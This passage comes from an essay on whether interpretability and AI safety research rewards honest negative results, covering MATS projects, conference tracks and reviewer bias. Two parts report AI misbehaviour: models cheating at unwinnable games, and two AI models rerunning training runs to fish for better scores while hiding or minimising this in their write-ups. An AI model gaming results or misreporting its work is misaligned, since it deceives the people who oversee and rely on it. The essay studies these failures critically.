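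Kantamneni had earlier found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them with something like trigonometry. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(ab) = log a + log b, so Newgas wondered whether models multiply by adding logarithms the same way. He adapted Kantamneni's code and found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number. But removing it had no significant effect, and he found no sign of the circles.

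Newgas gave some reasons why the idea may have been wrong from the start. For example, logarithms are awkward for these networks to compute, and the circles help with tasks such as finding a number's last digit, which have no equivalent for logarithms. He concluded only that models probably don't multiply in the way they add. This analysis is much better than just reporting that the idea didn't work. The natural positive control would be to run his adapted code on addition, where it should find the circles.

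He was similarly frank about the other two projects. In one, he measured how many random facts a small network could memorise, and later learned that his answer was already a standard result. In the other, he improved a new kind of SAE slightly but couldn't convince himself that its features were good enough to justify more work.

One reader replied that people should write more posts about failures, but that these projects hardly counted because most failed projects are never written up. This reader wanted to hear about projects that were abandoned earlier, and about embarrassing mistakes that other newcomers could avoid. In *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), Newgas said he had switched from "failed" to "minor" after people complained about the word. The new batch included an attempt to make instructions more or less prominent to a model by adjusting how "uppercase"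 they were. The method looked promising at first but stopped working on a more advanced model, and a second attempt produced confusing plots. Newgas still thinks the idea is plausible, so the result is inconclusive.

Newgas got into MATS, but MATS lists his mentor as Buck Shlegeris, not Nanda, and his project there was about AI coding agents that might sabotage their users' software. His case therefore doesn't show that Nanda rewarded a negative result.

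Nanda's scholars in the following cohort, MATS 9.0, published several cautious reports. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh used a research sprint to study why models cheat at games they can't win fairly. They let each model trade points for a hint, and found that three leading models cheated more when a hint required more points. They ran only 20 games for each number of points, so the margin of error for any one number is wide, but the trend was similar for all three models and in both chess and noughts and crosses. They also found that one model, o3, was more likely to cheat after it had tried and failed to read its opponent's code. They couldn't explain this. They said that they had proved nothing about the models' motives and didn't plan to take these experiments further.

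Other scholars in the cohort tested activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports some success on tasks close to the oracles' training, which works as a partial positive control, but little on the safety tasks the scholars cared about. The version for the 2026 ICML conference, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, has a narrower title that fits the evidence better. It also suggests that many of the apparent successes came from the oracles paraphrasing the text near an activation, which they had learned to predict during training, rather than detecting anything deeper about the model.

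In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a second group of MATS scholars started from these complaints and changed the training data so that paraphrasing nearby text would no longer be enough. The new oracles were modestly but significantly less vague and less prone to making things up. The group also released a set of tests for future oracles and some preliminary negative results of its own.

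## Whether selection, publication and careers reward honest negative results

In April 2025, a month after his team reported its disappointing results with SAEs, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability has a healthy culture. He admitted that accepting his own negative results can be hard, but said he had received "nothing but positive feedback for publishing negative results". He also argued that exaggerating is a bad strategy even for a selfish researcher. He finds exaggeration in papers pretty easy to spot, and thinks researchers should care most about impressing experienced people in the field, who are the hardest to fool.

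Nanda's experience may not carry over to a newcomer. He leads a team at a major lab, so people read what he publishes, and anyone who found his negative results dull had little reason to tell him. An unknown applicant with the same results might hear nothing. Praising a result also commits a reader to much less than offering the researcher a job or a place at a conference.

### Hype and criticism in interpretability

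In May 2024, Anthropic published a paper on SAEs in large models. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, called the experiments brilliant but had hoped for more. He had listed ten things the paper might achieve and given each a probability. The probabilities added up to 3.74 expected achievements, and he counted three. His main complaint was about presentation. He thought Anthropic had relied on hand-picked examples, had not shown that SAEs could compete with other ways of changing a model's behaviour, and had oversold the work's importance for safety. He began to suspect "safety washing".

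Casper partly blamed this kind of publicity for a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the inability to follow how an AI model reaches its conclusions. A commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers had said openly how much remained to be done, and blamed Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind the memo. Casper thought this was basically fair, but still wanted researchers to write defensively to make their claims harder to misuse. Another commenter said it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that eye-catching results get people excited about interpretability. A third asked whether steering a model with SAEs counted as a practical use. Casper answered that Anthropic hadn't compared it with a baseline, though he conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult.

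The episode partly supports Nanda. Casper, an experienced reader, noticed the missing baselines on the day the paper came out, and the forum where he posted his criticism featured it. Within a year, researchers at DeepMind and MATS compared SAEs with strong baselines on a different task and published the disappointing results. But Casper also pointed out that a *New York Times* article accompanied the paper. Journalists and officials can't easily tell when an interpretability paper exaggerates, so a lab might gain from overselling its work to them even if every expert discounts it.

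### Reviewers who miss the problem

Newcomers have to impress conference reviewers, who may know little about interpretability. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Submissions had grown tenfold in less than a decade, while the number of qualified reviewers had grown much more slowly.

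As an invented example, suppose three people review an overclaimed paper, and each has a 70% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that all three miss it is about 3%. If the reviewers are less expert and each has only a 30% chance of noticing, the chance that all three miss it rises to 34%. An author who tries three conferences, with new reviewers each time, then has a 72% chance that all the reviewers miss it at one or more of them. Reviewers can reject a paper for other reasons, but the example shows how exaggeration could help an author at a conference but not with Nanda.

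Experts may also notice a problem too late. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper about training models while protecting the privacy of people in the data. Other researchers then argued that its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues list several such disputes. These disputes don't show that the authors meant to mislead anyone, but an author who did exaggerate could receive the same rewards before critics found the problem.

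Researchers who criticise published work may get little credit for it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one who found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the new method's inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this, so he reported it only on Twitter. In another case, a published critique received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience. Some of them have also written refutations, so they would benefit if conferences valued such work more.

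They add that uncorrected errors mostly harm junior researchers, who are more likely to build on a false result. When a newcomer can't reproduce the work of a famous lab, she and others may assume that she made a mistake. People are more likely to listen to an established researcher who reports the same failure.

### Getting into the research phase

An expert chooses who gets a place in Nanda's own stream, so exaggeration should do little to help. The sprint was to have about 16 pairs competing for roughly four places. A pair with a careful negative result should beat every pair with a flimsy positive one, but it could still lose to four pairs with solid positive results, which would be consistent with his advice.

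Nanda said that he had helped eight to ten of those who missed out in the previous cohort turn their sprint projects into papers, and that five had found other mentors in the programme.

Nanda told applicants that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top conference as joint first author, though he called publication a bonus and good research the priority. Of the five highlights he listed from his scholars' work, four were discoveries or new methods. The fifth was work on fundamental problems with SAEs, along with a follow-up that mostly fixed them, so the work he is proudest of includes at least some criticism of a popular method.

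If nearly every scholar publishes a paper, either few of their ideas fail, or many failures become papers, or scholars drop failing ideas and work on something else. The last is probably common. Nanda tells researchers to find out as fast as possible whether a direction is doomed, and thinks supervisors should help them decide when to abandon one. This helps a scholar who has 12 weeks to write a paper, but it also leaves many failures unpublished, even if nobody is hiding them.

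MATS as a whole advertises more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 publications have at least 59 citations each. It adds that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. These figures show that its fellows publish a lot and that other researchers use their work, but not how many of the publications report null results, how many null results the fellows never wrote up, or whether fellows with null results had more trouble finding jobs.

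A programme that advertises its citations has some reason to prefer projects that attract them, and even a successful negative result may attract few. One materials scientist, answering a Springer Nature survey, recalled showing that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal existed only because of false positives. Research on it then more or less stopped, so although many people read the paper, few cited it. The scientist did gain a reputation for being careful.

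MATS has published some details about an earlier group of 36 scholars who stayed on for four months in 2024. About three quarters of them shared their results in some form, such as a blog post or code, and roughly half had a peer-reviewed paper. When MATS followed up about five months later, three of the 18 respondents had no job. MATS didn't compare scholars with positive and negative results, and 18 responses would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

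For its Winter 2027 cohort, MATS first asked all applicants about their background and gave them a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who reached the empirical work test took a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. This gave them less room to show how they handle a failed hypothesis than Nanda's 12-hour task did. They could still describe a negative result they had already published, or later show this skill if a mentor set a work test.

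### What conferences and journals ask for

Conferences have recently made more room for negative results. For its main track, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results". Its examples of this type include a 2016 paper on why neural networks perform well on data they haven't seen. The paper made a strong case against researchers' assumption that the explanation was much the same as for older kinds of model.

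The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines are demanding too. A paper can't just report that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. It must support the negative result with deeper analysis, and the result must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. The paper doesn't have to offer a way round the problem it reports.

These criteria would suit the work on SAEs, because many researchers had expected SAEs to be useful, but not Newgas's finding that language models probably don't multiply by adding logarithms, because few people had an opinion about this. Inconclusive results don't fit the criteria at all.

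Asking for surprising negative results makes some sense, since a negative result matters more if people believed the hypothesis. But surprising negative results are also more likely to be wrong, just as exciting positive ones are. If informed people think a hypothesis is 80% likely to be true, and a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate gives a null result, the hypothesis still has a 46% chance of being true. With 98% power, a null result would leave only an 8% chance. NeurIPS therefore has good reason to ask for more than one failed experiment, though few applicants could meet that standard in 12 hours.

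Authors can also submit negative results to the general category, where NeurIPS counts new insights from evaluating existing methods as original work and asks reviewers to consider whether authors are honest about their work's weaknesses. A comparison between SAEs and simpler probes could go there. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published acceptance rates by category, so it isn't clear which is easier to get into.

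The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) sets a standard much closer to Nanda's advice. Its *Acceptance Criteria* gives most weight to whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. The other criterion is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or claim less. An applicant who has overclaimed from 20 dialogues could fix this by reporting her result as inconclusive, but it would still have to interest some of TMLR's readers.

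TMLR also reviews papers for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published findings. The challenge began in 2018 as a small community experiment and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, describes failures to reproduce a result as "as valuable as confirmations" if authors carefully document what they tried. It also concedes that machine learning's usual emphasis on novelty doesn't easily reward this work.

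The new track carries somewhat less prestige than the main one. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper before the authors present it at the conference, and the paper doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The track covers only attempts to check published claims, so an applicant who tests her own idea and finds that it fails can't submit that result to it.

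Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a more confrontational track, in which conferences would publish reviewed critiques of earlier papers, whose authors would take part in the review. They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible even when its authors' account of it is misleading. NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025 in its new pilot track for position papers (NeurIPS, 2025). No major conference seems to have created the proposed track since. The reproducibility track and the new contribution type cover some of the same ground, but NeurIPS doesn't credit the proposal for either.

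A workshop is a more realistic target for most newcomers. Nanda signed the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2025 call for papers, which invited any paper with a convincing argument that it furthered the field. The organisers later promised to take an "expansive view" of what that could mean. The workshop's 2026 announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work at any stage, including evaluations of existing methods. None of these announcements mentions negative results specifically, but an author could reasonably argue that showing where a popular tool fails furthers the field.

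Some workshops are specifically for negative results. The *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* series covers machine learning in general. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP accepts explanations of why a method shouldn't be expected to work and evidence of faults in widely used data and metrics. It also takes preliminary results from unusual approaches, which might suit an applicant with an interesting failure and little time. But a paper there will probably impress employers less than one in the main track of a top conference.

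### Null results in other sciences

Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, and 85% thought it important to share null results. Of those who had obtained mostly or only null results, 68% had shared them or tried to, 30% had submitted them to a journal, and about 17% had got a paper accepted. The acceptance rate was 58%, so more null results went unpublished because researchers didn't submit them than because journals rejected them. But researchers may not submit because they expect rejection, and only 15% knew of a journal that encouraged null results.

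Publishing negative results seemed to help careers more often than it hurt them. Among 1,228 researchers whose papers had been accepted by journals, 20% reported a benefit to their career and 6% reported harm. Springer Nature's summary reports that 20% had negative experiences, but many of these were feelings of failure or worries about what colleagues would think.

Springer Nature's survey has weaknesses. The company sells journals, so it benefits if researchers submit more papers. It recruited respondents from its own audience, and people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer. The career figures leave out everyone whose paper was rejected. Nearly half of the respondents worked in medicine or biology, and the list of fields has no separate entry for computer science. Springer Nature also counted inconclusive results as null results, so the figures can't show whether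 journals treat the two differently.

There is better evidence that reviewers are biased, though it comes from orthopaedics. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers one of two nearly identical versions of an invented paper, one reporting a difference between two treatments and the other reporting none. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the null version 80% of the time. They also spotted fewer of the deliberate errors in the positive version and gave its methods a higher score, even though the methods were the same.

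Feynman described the same bias in physicists, but here it affected people judging someone else's work. It also counts against Nanda's claim that experienced readers recognize weak positive results, since these reviewers were less critical when they read a positive result. Even so, 80% is a high approval rate for a null result.

Reviewers can also push authors to search their data in ways that produce false positives. One team reported that peer review took two years for its randomised trial on research funding and one year for its randomised trial on unnecessary care at the end of life. Neither trial had found a clear effect. For one of the papers, reviewers asked the team to try other statistical models, replace the main outcome with one of four alternatives, and drop an outcome it had chosen in advance. The team admitted that neither trial was perfect, but these changes would have given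 it several more chances to find a positive result by luck.

### When an AI writes the paper

AI models can now run experiments and write them up, so producing a plausible paper takes much less work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what two models did when their research failed. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch then compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

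An honest report from Fable 5 would have presented a negative result. Instead, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

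This was one task with two models, so it doesn't show how often AI models exaggerate. But an applicant who hands most of a project to a model risks sending Nanda an overclaimed result without knowing it, for example if the model tried all 32 layers and reported only the best. Nanda holds applicants responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and his rule against machine-made filler will exclude some lazy applications, but a fluent write-up can be just as misleading. Owen and Bye could detect the fishing because they had the models' transcripts, and a mentor who sees only a write-up would find it much harder.

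The journal TMLR allows authors to use language models to help with writing, but expects the ideas, claims and results to come from humans, and promises to examine poor submissions that seem largely machine-written. AI may also make results easier to check. NeurIPS's reproducibility track invited papers that use AI to replicate published research or test how well AI can do it. These checks also need to be verified, because a model that keeps trying analyses until one scores well would be a poor judge of other people's results.
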